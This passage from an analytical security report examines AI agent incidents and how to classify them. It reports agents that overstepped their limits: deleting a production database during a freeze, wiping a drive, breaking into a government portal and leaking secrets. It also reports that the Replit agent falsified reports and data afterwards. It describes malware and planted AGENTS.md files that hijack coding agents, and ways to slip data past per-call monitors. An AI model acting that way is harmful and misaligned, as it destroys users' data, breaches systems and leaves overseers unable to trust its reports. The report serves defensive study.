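The AI step led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. The sample's roughly 20,000 files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000, so ordinary code probably caused most of the damage. In a second phase, which required no AI, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

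Wiz suggests that the attacker accepted this unreliability because AI is flexible and its novelty might help the malware avoid detection. Comparing the agents' actions with their task would not have exposed the attack, because they were asked to search for files and did so. A defender would have had to notice that a software package, not the developer, had started them.

### Attacks in 2026

A later attack relied on agents more heavily. OpenClawAI, a website about AI agents, reports that an attacker released malicious versions of an editor extension for Trivy, a security scanner. To steal data, the added code started any of five AI coding tools on the developer's machine and prompted them to inspect the system, write a report and upload it through the developer's GitHub login. If the agents were as unreliable as those in the Nx attack, most of these attempts would have failed.

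Malware can also use an agent to stay on a machine. Tenable, a security company, describes malware that looks for installed coding agents and adds a hook, a command that the agent's program runs automatically. The hook restarts the malware whenever the developer opens a session, without manipulating the model.

In both attacks, the intruder's code was already running on the victim's machine. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October, reports a case that may have needed only text. Coding agents such as Codex read a file called AGENTS.md when they start in a folder, and follow it as project instructions. Forever Security found one in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions to change the agent's own configuration and install a malicious npm package. Forever's software recognised the package and blocked it before any code ran.

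The researchers then put the original file on an isolated machine, where Codex followed it and ran the malware. They also got a similar attack to work on Claude Code. Operating systems make users approve a downloaded program before it runs, but a text file needs no approval. In their test, a web page saved the file to Downloads without the user agreeing to it. Marc David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever could not determine how the file got into the customer's Downloads folder.

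Forever Security, which sells protection against such attacks, says that about half its customers run agents in their Downloads folders, though its customers may not be typical. It also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are designed to follow the file. Either company could still change the design, for instance by having the agent ask before it follows instructions found in Downloads.

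The attack was only partly living off the land, because the agent had to fetch malware, which led to the attack's detection. If the file had contained instructions to send out documents with the tools the agent already had, there would have been no known package to block.

### Removing, logging and baselines

Some of the government guidance on living off the land also applies to agents. CISA recommends uninstalling software that a machine does not need, choosing a small set of administration tools, and blocking the rest or raising an alert when someone uses them. A developer who has stopped using Gemini's command-line tool can remove it without losing anything. The Nx attack also supports restricting the tools that remain, since Gemini's folder restriction stopped about the same share of runs as Claude's refusals did.

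CISA also recommends logging the full text of commands, which default settings often omit. A log entry showing only that someone ran a database tool is of little use, because administrators run it too. The command's arguments show whether that person copied the account database. For an agent, the equivalent is to log the recipient and body of each email it sends.

Aviatrix would also record where the instruction for each call came from. This is harder because the program can log everything the agent read before a call, but not which passage led to it.

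A company with good logs can build a baseline of normal behaviour and investigate departures from it. CISA gives the example of a program that a company always runs with the same command or under the same account. It also suggests recording the order in which programs usually run. For a mail summariser the baseline is simple, since any outgoing message is abnormal. The office assistant's work changes with every request, so a new recipient or an unusual attachment may mean only that the company has a new supplier.

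Baselines can miss attacks as well. If an intruder has been in the network for years, the record of normal behaviour may include the intruder's. Bargury told Schwartz that Microsoft's behaviour analytics might detect someone holding many conversations with Copilot, but not an attack consisting of one carefully aimed message.

The main drawback is false alarms. Vulnerability scanners and automated maintenance often do things that look suspicious, and CISA's test teams have found companies with more alerts than their analysts could handle. The Center for Internet Security's *Living off the Land* warns that flagging every encoded PowerShell command, a common way to hide malicious code, will at first produce false positives. It advises running the search offline to count the results before turning the search into an alert. *Living off the Land (LotL) Classifier Open-Source Project* describes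 the same difficulty at Adobe, where Cotaie, Boros and colleagues built a classifier because an attacker's commands are often hard to tell from an administrator's.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful calls while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would raise 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need 84 hours of analyst time a day, which is more than ten people working full time.

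For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 11,000. A rule against a summariser sending mail could meet that standard, but a rule that flags the office assistant whenever it writes to a new address almost certainly could not.

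## Damage when no attacker is involved

Agents also do damage during ordinary work. "Misuse" is an awkward word for this because it suggests that a person is misusing something. ASI02 covers any unsafe use of a legitimate tool within the agent's privileges, whether or not a person is misusing it. The OECD's incident monitor also uses the word loosely. Its machine-written entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which is not an official OECD view, attributes the loss of a company's database to the AI system's "malfunction and misuse", even though the user had told the agent not to change anything.

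### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is an online service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's description. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) reports that he had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software, and that the agent had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live company database.

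The agent could do this because it had access to the production database, which holds a business's real records. The freeze existed only as text in the model's context. No software between the model and the database enforced it, so the database accepted the agent's commands.

Afterwards, the agent produced false reports, invented user data, and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

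Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced three changes after the deletion. Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without letting the agent make them. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze during development can destroy only test data.

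### Antigravity and the cache

Google launched Antigravity, a program for writing software with agents, in November 2025. Nine days later, it deleted everything on a drive belonging to a photographer and graphic designer from Greece. The user was working on an application and had asked the agent to delete the server's cache (temporary files that a program can recreate) before restarting the server.

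According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D*, Google's Antigravity agent ran the Windows folder-removal command on the top level of the D: drive instead of on the project's folder. The command included options to delete everything inside and to skip Windows' confirmation prompt. The files also bypassed the Recycle Bin, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), and the user could recover little.

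Google's Antigravity agent could delete anything on the drive, although its task involved only one folder. It was running in Turbo mode, which lets it execute commands without asking the user. Google could have had Antigravity refuse any deletion outside the project folder, which would have prevented the loss without interrupting the user. Google initially said publicly only that it was aware of the report and was investigating.

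Another Antigravity user described a different kind of overreach in a post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*. The agent read a file of secrets, printed the access tokens for the user's Telegram bots, and used them to try to send messages to several chats. It had also started preparing to deploy the software, which the user had not asked for. This is one person's account, but it is useful because the agent found a credential that nobody had assigned to it and used it on an outside service.

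### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the Australian government released.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal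 information or credentials, or had deleted anything.

OpenAI had asked for research, which requires reading websites, and the agent could send requests to servers on the internet. It had no control that distinguished reading a published table from making someone else's server run commands. A list of approved websites might not have helped, since it would probably include a government statistics portal.

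*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's handling of the incident. The government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### The missing configuration file

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords during a routine code review. When the assistant could not find its configuration file, it read all the environment variables on the computer, which are settings that an operating system passes to programs. Developers often keep passwords in them. The assistant also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions, and the passwords it exposed included some for production systems.

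An agent can expose a password just by reading it, because the password stays in the context sent to the model, often on another company's servers. The program running the agent may also save the password in a transcript. A developer who needed one setting would probably have looked up only that setting, or asked a colleague where the file was.

### Forbidden targets and permitted actions

In the Replit, Antigravity and Medicare cases, the agent used a tool it was allowed to use on a target that was off limits. Deleting a database table and clearing a folder are ordinary development tasks, but they caused harm here because the agent did them in the wrong database and the wrong folder. An engineer could have written rules in advance that prohibited changes to that database and deletions outside a given directory.

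The three targets were off limits in different ways. Lemkin had explicitly forbidden the change. The Antigravity user had never mentioned the rest of the drive, because most people would not think to. OpenAI's rules may have permitted the agent's requests to the Medicare portal, but Services Australia, which owns the portal, had no say in those rules and had not authorised the requests. So the Medicare case fits "within its granted privileges" only if that means the privileges OpenAI granted, and an Australian investigator would call it a break-in.

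Other accidents involve no forbidden target. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, some of them showing customer billing records or unreleased features. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that developers had asked coding agents to make a change and show the result before and after. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but could not attach an image, and agents working in a terminal could not drag one into a browser as a person would. So the agents created new public repositories, put the screenshots there, and linked to them from the private pull request.

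The agents worked with the developers' access, which included permission to create public repositories, and publishing an image on GitHub is normal. A rule against new public repositories would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop developers from releasing open-source projects. A rule that blocked only the leak would have to depend on what the images showed.

Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports a test of similar situations by Cyberhaven, a data security company. Cyberhaven gave agents permission to publish externally and assigned them simulated corporate publishing tasks. Across five models, the agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks. The test shows that letting agents publish externally is risky when their material includes confidential information, but it does not measure how often agents disclose such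 information at real companies, whose publishing tasks may seldom involve confidential files.

The approval process can sometimes expose secrets. When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the approval in a settings file. If the command contained a password, the file can contain it too, and some developers have published that file along with their code. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in places such as older versions of the code and saved agent conversations. In these cases a person had approved the command, and it may have worked as intended.

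### Why the agents did it

At least three kinds of error can cause an agent to do damage without an attacker. It can misread an instruction, such as by treating a narrow request as permission for a much larger job. It can be wrong about its environment, such as which folder it is in. Or it can be over-persistent, working around an obstacle in a way its user would not have accepted.

| Case | Most likely cause | A limit that would have prevented it |
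|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Wrong belief about the database, then disregard of the freeze | No write access to production data |
| Antigravity drive | Wrong belief about the folder | Deletions confined to the project |
| Telegram tokens | Misread scope of the request | Secrets kept out of the agent's reach |
| Medicare portal | Over-persistence | No access to outside servers beyond published data |
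| Exposed passwords | Over-persistence | No live passwords on the development machine |
| GitHub screenshots | Over-persistence | No right to create public repositories |

Some of these assignments are uncertain. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes the drive deletion as a misinterpreted command, but the agent was right to delete something and did so in the wrong place. It may have been mistaken about where the cache was, or it may have known the location but written the path incorrectly.

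The cause is harder to establish in the Replit case. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. If so, it had misjudged the state of the database. However, a model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is itself generated text and may not be accurate, and this agent had already given a false report about recovery. An investigator with the logs could check whether the queries came back empty, but the agent's claim that it panicked is weak evidence of why it acted as it did.

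The evidence for over-persistence is better, because it comes from the order of events. In the Medicare case, the agent failed to get data from one institution and then broke into another's portal. The coding assistant failed to find a file and then read every variable. When Glow reproduced the screenshot leak in a laboratory, the agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it needed to host the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". This reasoning is also generated text, but it matches what the agent did and the gap in GitHub's program.

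### Does the cause matter to a defender?

One argument for ignoring why an agent makes a harmful call is that the limits in the table work regardless of the reason. An agent without write access to the production database cannot delete it, whether an attacker has fooled it, it has misunderstood the user, or the model has invented a reason. If a company waits to learn the cause before setting limits, the damage will already have happened.

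McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that CISA, the US standards agency NIST and the research centre CERT define an insider threat by access rather than intent, so the term covers an employee who emails the payroll to the wrong person as well as one who sells it. McDaniel argues that agents now have the same kind of access as employees, and recommends sandboxes, careful handling of credentials and deterministic hooks, which can block a tool call. Schuett (2026) makes a similar case in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, prompted by an accidental intrusion by OpenAI into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

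This is a good argument about which limits to set first, but it is weaker on how strong they need to be, because only an attacker looks for gaps in them. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and one task in 10,000 would end in a damaging accident, which works out to one accident every ten days. A check that catches 95% of these accidents would reduce this to one every 200 days, which many companies would accept. The same check would be poor protection against an attacker, who can keep trying.

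The calculation assumes that the check's failures are independent, which is often untrue even for accidents. The missing feature in GitHub's program led agents at hundreds of organisations to the same workaround. A check that missed this workaround once would probably have missed it every time.

The insider comparison also partly supports the opposing view. McDaniel maps agents to accidental, negligent and collusive insiders, who differ largely in their state of mind or degree of care. Organisations ignore intent when they decide who counts as a threat, but they need some account of the cause to detect incidents, assign blame and make repairs.

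Detection depends on the cause because each cause leaves different traces. The screenshot cases contained no injected instructions, so a filter that looks for them would have found nothing. Tools that scan code for passwords did not help because they read text, not images. Glow also found that 93% of the cases were in repositories under employees' personal usernames, which a company's own checks do not cover. Over-persistence leaves a more promising trace because a failed call is followed by attempts to reach the same goal another way. A monitor could flag an agent that starts probing a second server after the first denies it data. Such a monitor would also flag many harmless retries, and it would have missed the Antigravity deletion, which has no earlier refusal on record.

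OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for weeks. Its security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on September 10, and the agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

Blame is harder to settle without an attacker, because several parties could have prevented the damage. Replit bears most of the responsibility for the deleted database, because Lemkin gave clear instructions and its product did not enforce them. The Antigravity user had turned on Turbo mode, but Google offered it to people who are not professional developers and may not know what an unreviewed command can do. Services Australia ran a portal with a serious vulnerability, but it was OpenAI that ran the agent, without its usual safeguards.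 After the breach, Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam called for monitoring and clearer accountability (Robinson, 2026, *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*). Criminal law offers limited help, since hacking offences generally require a person who intended the access.

The right repair depends mainly on the cause. If an attacker's email had led to the screenshot leak, the company would remove the email and look for others like it. But the agents had a legitimate request and no legitimate way to fulfil it. If the company only banned public repositories, an agent might upload the next screenshot to an image-hosting site instead. With an approved way to attach pictures, agents would not need a workaround. Similarly, Services Australia can fix its portal, but the agent went to the portal only because an earlier target had blocked it.

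## Why harm from combinations is hard to classify

Investigators can list every call in the supplier email or the GitHub demonstration and still disagree about which weakness caused the harm. A four-step argument explains why:

1. A taxonomy assigns an incident to a weakness in one component or at one step.
2. Access rules allow or deny each tool call separately.
3. The harm comes from the calls together.
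4. So no single component is at fault, and the incident has no proper place in the taxonomy.

A taxonomy built around an agent's components can still have a class for harm from combinations. In *Agentic AI*, OWASP starts from a diagram of those components, then asks whether the agent plans its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. Its tool misuse category covers chains of tools, which OWASP warns can get around security controls even when each tool enforces its own restrictions. But the resulting categories overlap: OWASP puts agent hijacking, in which planted data makes an agent take unintended actions, under both tool misuse and goal manipulation.

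The claim about access rules is mostly true. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call per-action authorization the dominant safeguard for agents. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes one such design. A language model labels each proposed tool call with attributes, such as whether it matches the user's request, and a fixed policy uses them to allow or deny the call. In the paper's example, a planted note directs a refund to the wrong person. The policy denies that payment, and the agent then pays the right person. The policy can catch the error because the payment is wrong by itself. Some designs also track where data came from. Based on published descriptions, Pandey and colleagues credit two of these with covering seven of their eight classes of failure.

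### What a check without memory must allow

Suppose the office assistant's company wants to keep salaries confidential and checks each tool call separately. On Monday, the employee asks whether a pay rise fits the department's budget, so the assistant has to read the salary file. On Tuesday, the employee asks for a meeting with a partner company, so the assistant has to email the partner some possible times.

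The check judges each call separately, including the call that reads the salary file and the call that emails the partner.

- Monday's task requires *f*(*r*) = allow.
- Tuesday's task requires *f*(*m*) = allow.
- The check has no memory, so its verdict on *m* is the same whether or not *r* came before. It therefore allows *r* followed by *m*.

The check can block that sequence only by denying *r* or *m*, which would also block a legitimate task. A better model or a longer list of rules has the same limit if it checks one call at a time.

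This version of the proof does not apply to a check that also considers the user's request, as MetaPermit does. Such a check can refuse to open the salary file when the employee only wants a meeting. But the proof still holds if a single honest request needs both calls, as in the supplier email case, where the employee had asked the assistant to compare two quotes and write to one of the suppliers.

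*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that work together. Suppose two agents are dangerous as a pair, but each is safe with a different partner. A certifier who approves every agent that belongs to a safe pair will approve both. To guarantee that any two approved agents are safe together, the certifier must reject at least one of them, even though it is safe with another partner. A monitor that could read every agent's context would avoid this problem, but the agents may belong to different companies.

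### Would reading the email help?

The text of an email is one of the call's arguments, so a per-call check could read it and deny any message that contains a salary. This would catch a careless leak in which the assistant copies the figure. It would be much less effective against an attacker, who can have the assistant paraphrase the figure ("about twice what the advert offered") or encode it.

Even a short meeting request can encode a salary. A week of five eight-hour days has 80 half-hour slots. An email that offers two of them in order of preference can take 80 × 79 = 6,320 forms, enough to encode any salary up to £600,000 to the nearest £100. The attacker only has to include the encoding scheme in the planted instructions.

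The assistant might also send any of those 6,320 emails to arrange a real meeting, so a check that denied them all would stop it from arranging meetings. Whether an email leaks a salary depends on how the assistant chose the times, which cannot be determined from the text. Leaking 500 salaries would take 500 emails, and the model might apply the code wrongly, but the attacker may want only one salary.

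### Harm within one run and between runs

Someone who saw the whole run could identify the harm from some combinations, but not all. *AGATE* (2026) implies that they always could, because according to the paper, the order, arguments and authorization of the calls determine whether a chain is harmful.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace as the record of one run of a system, and a trace property as a rule that each run either satisfies or breaks on its own. One of the paper's examples is that a system may not write to the network at any point after reading a file. To check this rule, a monitor has to remember only whether the system has read a file yet.

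That rule would stop the encoded salary from getting out, but it would also block every harmless email sent after a file read. The company would prefer a narrower rule that the meeting times must not depend on anyone's salary. One run isn't enough to test this rule, because it doesn't show which times the assistant would have offered if the salary had been different. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. The classic example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets not affect what other users observe.

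Pandey and colleagues apply the idea to an assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, an ordinary meeting fills a slot and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, a confidential interview fills the same slot and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are reasonable, but together they show that the offer depends on the reason. The policy requires, for any two runs *t* and *t′*:

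if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)), then *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t′*))

Here low(*t*) is the request and other non-confidential input, and hi(*t*) is the confidential context. *D* keeps the part of that context that may affect the answer, in this case which slots are free. obs(*t*) is what the agent discloses, and *α* keeps the details that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered.

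No single run can break this policy, because a run always agrees with itself. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag any run, so it detects no violations. This follows almost directly from the policy's definition. How much it matters depends on whether a company's rules have this form and whether the company can tolerate false alarms. If it can, a monitor could still block every disclosure that follows a confidential read.

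In an experiment, nine language models judged the steps of such runs one at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked a step, and the ninth, Kimi K2.6, did so in three trials, compared with one trial in a harmless comparison case. When the models were given both runs together, eight identified the violation every time and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 17 trials.

This is good evidence about monitors, but it doesn't show how often agents leak in this way. Pandey and colleagues found no such leak in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported one leak, but the software had only detected different wording in emails that offered identical slots.

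### Secure parts, insecure whole

The problem is older than language models. Systems that are each secure often become insecure when someone connects them, a problem McCullough (1988) examined in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*.

In a simple example, two machines that handle confidential messages reveal something together that neither reveals alone. Each machine announces only whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Each also sends a random number of messages, so its announcement alone reveals nothing about what it received. The machines are then connected so that they send their messages to each other, and only the first also receives messages from outside. Both count the same internal messages, so if they stop at the same moment, their announcements differ exactly when an odd number of outside messages has arrived.

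McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, later described a property called restrictiveness that does hold when systems are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that noninterference also holds if there is no feedback between the systems, and gave a method for connecting systems that do have feedback. Agents depend on feedback, since each tool result goes back to the model that chooses the next call. A designer would therefore need the method for systems with feedback or a stricter property than noninterference, and a language model comes with no proof that it meets the requirements of either.

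Recent papers prove similar results for agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) shows that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, because it requires one ability from each. A diagram with arrows between pairs of abilities cannot represent this, since neither ability leads to the forbidden one by itself. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) shows that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe, but that safe skills can form an unsafe combination. The first result holds because the paper assumes that a combination can do everything its parts can do alone. In practice, however, adding a confirmation step to an unsafe tool can make it acceptable.

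Database designers call a related difficulty the aggregation problem, in which each record is harmless but a large collection is not. The usual example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory. The switchboard may give out any one number, but the whole directory would show how the agency is organised. If each query were checked only on its own, someone could collect the whole directory one number at a time.

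Pandey and colleagues tested this kind of failure on a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. Without a guard, an agent running on the open model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 runs, no measurable improvement. A guard that kept a running total prevented every failure and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. An agent running on Gemma 4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

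### Vulnerability or intended behaviour

Someone may still be at fault despite these results. The per-call check is itself a component, and its designer chose to give it no memory. Someone also chose to give one agent access to both the salary file and outside email. The weakness lies in how these parts combine, which several people could have changed.

Vendors have to decide whether such a weakness is a vulnerability in their product. Their decision seems to depend partly on whether they own all the parts involved. Microsoft ran every service that EchoLeak passed through, and it accepted and fixed the flaw, which has a CVE number. The GitHub demonstration combined GitHub's server, Anthropic's desktop program and a user's approval settings, and OWASP's public tracker of agent incidents lists neither a vendor advisory nor a CVE for it. But Slack ran all of Slack AI and still replied at first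 that searching public channels was intended behaviour.

A better test is whether the result breaks a promise to the user, even if each part works as designed. Slack's users had reason to expect that a private channel's contents would not reach anyone outside it. The test is harder to apply to the AGENTS.md attack, because coding agents are supposed to follow that file, and a user who downloads one by accident has no clear promise to rely on.

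The decision also affects statistics. A demonstration with no CVE and no victims may be missing from the databases behind OWASP's 2026 ranking, even if it reveals a common weakness.

### One incident, seven labels

OWASP's tracker also labels each incident with categories from the agent list. EchoLeak is labeled as goal hijack, tool misuse, and memory and context poisoning. The GitHub demonstration has the same three labels plus insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, although only one agent took part. A February 2025 case has seven of the ten labels. In that case, text on a web page led ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, to open pages where the user was logged in and expose private data.

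An earlier version of the tracker, which used the categories of OWASP's longer taxonomy, gave EchoLeak one label, the GitHub case two and the Operator case three. The incidents had not changed, so the increase in labels reflects a change in classification.

OWASP's own publications are also inconsistent. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the launch post for the agent list, cites EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack and a "GitHub MCP exploit" as a supply chain problem. If the second is the Invariant Labs demonstration, supply chain is not among the five categories the tracker gives it. The post did not have to list all five, but the category it gives should be one of them.

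Outside contributors propose some of the labels for incidents. In May 2026, ppcvote (2026) submitted three incidents involving cryptocurrency agents. One involved Freysa, an agent in a public game whose only rule was never to approve an outgoing transfer. After 481 failed attempts, a player persuaded it that its transfer function approved incoming money, and it paid out about $47,000. ppcvote proposed the labels goal hijack and human-agent trust exploitation but not tool misuse, even though the agent used a legitimate tool in an unintended way.

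An incident can involve several weaknesses, so giving it several labels can be correct. But this makes label totals a misleading measure of how common each weakness is. The EchoLeak, GitHub and Operator cases have 15 labels between them. Tool misuse accounts for 3 of these, or 20%, but it appears in all three incidents.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of 7,725 entries, is an unreliable measure of how often one incident fits several categories. Its labels come from OWASP's two lists, MITRE ATLAS and a NIST risk framework. When its software finds duplicate reports of an incident, it merges them and keeps every label from each. If one report is labelled goal hijack, a second tool misuse, and a third both of these plus memory poisoning, the merged entry has three labels. A widely reported incident can therefore collect more labels than an obscure one with the same weaknesses.

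The index also includes entries that are not incidents in the ordinary sense, such as one for each test in a well-known vulnerability scanner. Each entry's quality tier separates curated and reviewed records from automatic ones. A fair measurement would use only curated records and count labels before merging. Ideally, two people would label each incident independently, so that researchers could separate real overlap from disagreement between the labelers.

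### Component or actor

OWASP's 2026 division between its two lists, which Invicti describes as one between components and actors, may not always settle where an incident belongs. The security company Mend.io applies the division by asking whether a system can call tools or other systems, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to and what depends on that. A program that only classifies incoming invoices is clearly a component, and the office assistant is clearly an actor.

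Copilot at the time of EchoLeak is harder to classify. It searched mail and files, which makes it an actor by the first question, but it only wrote an answer on the employee's screen. The chat window then leaked the data by fetching an image that the answer referred to. According to Invicti, the component list's entry on improper output handling now covers this kind of automatic fetching. The theft therefore belongs on both lists.

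OWASP's earlier practice suggests that such overlap is common. Claw Times reports that OWASP's round-up for the first quarter of 2026 mapped each of eight incidents to both lists.

The distinction between components and actors helps in deciding which guidance to read, but it does not resolve how to classify harm from combinations, because whether a model is an actor can depend on what it is connected to. A summariser that only returns text is a component. If another team adds a script that emails each summary to a customer, the system can disclose private data outside the company, even though nobody has changed the summariser.

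### Four ways to sort the same incidents

Analysts can classify incidents by root cause, the attacker's step, consequence or data flow. The table applies each method to three incidents.

| Incident | Root cause | Attacker's step | Consequence | Flow of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration | One session could use public and private repositories | Planted instructions, then theft through a tool | No victim, because researchers owned the account | Public issue → agent → private repositories → public pull request |
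| Rival's price | No rule kept the quote out of the email | None | A supplier learned a confidential price | Quote → agent → competing supplier |
| Replit deletion | Write access to production data during a freeze | None | Lost records, later restored | No data left the company |

Classifying by root cause is the most useful approach for deciding what to fix, and OWASP's lists mostly do this. It works poorly for counting incidents that involve combinations, because one incident may have several root causes. Any one of three changes would have stopped the theft from the mail summariser, so each missing safeguard could equally be called the root cause, and choosing one means judging who should have acted.

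MITRE ATLAS classifies threats by the attacker's step. This preserves the order of a chain of tool calls but leaves out accidents such as the Replit deletion, which had no attacker.

Classifying incidents by their consequences is the best way to measure harm to people, and it covers both attacks and accidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, annotates incidents in the AI Incident Database and requires four elements for AI harm: an affected entity, a harm event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. That link can be hard to establish when harm passes through several systems, as it did in EchoLeak. Consequences also give little guidance on prevention, since a stolen file is the same loss whether it left by email or in a pull request.

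A classification by data flow records where the data came from, what it passed through and where it went. It puts EchoLeak, the GitHub demonstration and the Slack AI attack in one class, because each has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. This is the best basis for classifying theft through combinations, and it shows designers a path to block. It is little use for deletions or runaway costs, and it can miss the scheduling assistant, whose answer contained no confidential text. The public index has fields for the attack method, the affected product and the impact, but none for the data flow.

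An incident record can include all four instead of choosing one. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* partly does this by recording separately what started an incident, what the agent could reach, which guardrail was present and whether it held. These fields still don't fully fit a harmful chain of permitted calls. In the salary example, the per-call check was present and worked as its designer intended, so "held" and "failed" are both misleading. The record would also need to state which combinations the check was supposed to cover.

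## General-purpose tools and narrow tools

Designers can prevent some harm before any check runs by limiting what each tool can do. A general-purpose tool, such as a command shell, web browser or code interpreter, can be used for many tasks. A narrow tool performs one operation, such as saving a report.

A tool is coarse if it can reach a wide range of effects, where an effect is any change to a system or any disclosure of data. To be within reach, an effect has to be something the tool's code can do, its credential permits, and the computer and network around it let through:

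reach = code ∩ credential ∩ surroundings

A shell's code can do almost anything, so in practice only the credential and the surroundings limit it.

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to how much it can do. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave one agent 83 tools for ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests. Another agent could do far more with a single tool that could send any request to the same platform. Adding a narrow tool also does not limit what an agent can do with its other tools. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that limiting the web-fetching tool to approved sites does not keep the agent off other sites if it also has a shell.

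### Two ways to write a file

OWASP illustrates the choice with an application that has to write output to a file. The developer can give the application a shell or build a function that only writes files. Suppose the office assistant has to save a weekly price comparison in a reports folder.

| | Shell | File-writing function |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Every file and program the account can use, and any network address the computer can contact | Files in the reports folder |
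| What the model supplies | A command, which may contain a whole program | A file name and the contents |
| What a reviewer checks before release | The account's permissions, the installed programs, stored passwords and network access | The function's code, and which other programs use the folder |
| What a reviewer checks at each call | Everything the command will do, including through programs it starts | The file name and the contents |

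The function must still reject names that lead out of the folder, and it must not overwrite a file that someone needs. A less obvious problem, described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, is that a folder can contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. The software therefore has to follow the link before it checks the path. The reviewer also has to know whether another program automatically runs any file that appears in the folder, because then the function can start programs too.

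A reviewer can finish those checks, but a shell command can be arbitrarily complicated. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) gives the example of renaming a variable in a software project. The agent's command contains a Python program that edits four files, followed by instructions to format the code, check it and run the tests. A reviewer would have to read all of it before approving it.

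The program that runs the agent has the same difficulty because, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a shell gives it only a string of text, "the same shape for every action". A dedicated tool has separate, typed arguments, which the program can validate, show to the user and record. For example, an editing tool can block a write to a file that has changed since the model last read it. Logs are also easier to use, because an entry for a file-writing call names the effect, while an investigator has to work out what a shell command did.

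*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares declared tools with command-line access on 14 points and reaches a similar conclusion. It rates declared tools better for access control and audit trails, and command-line access better for setup, speed and cost.

### What agents gain from coarse tools

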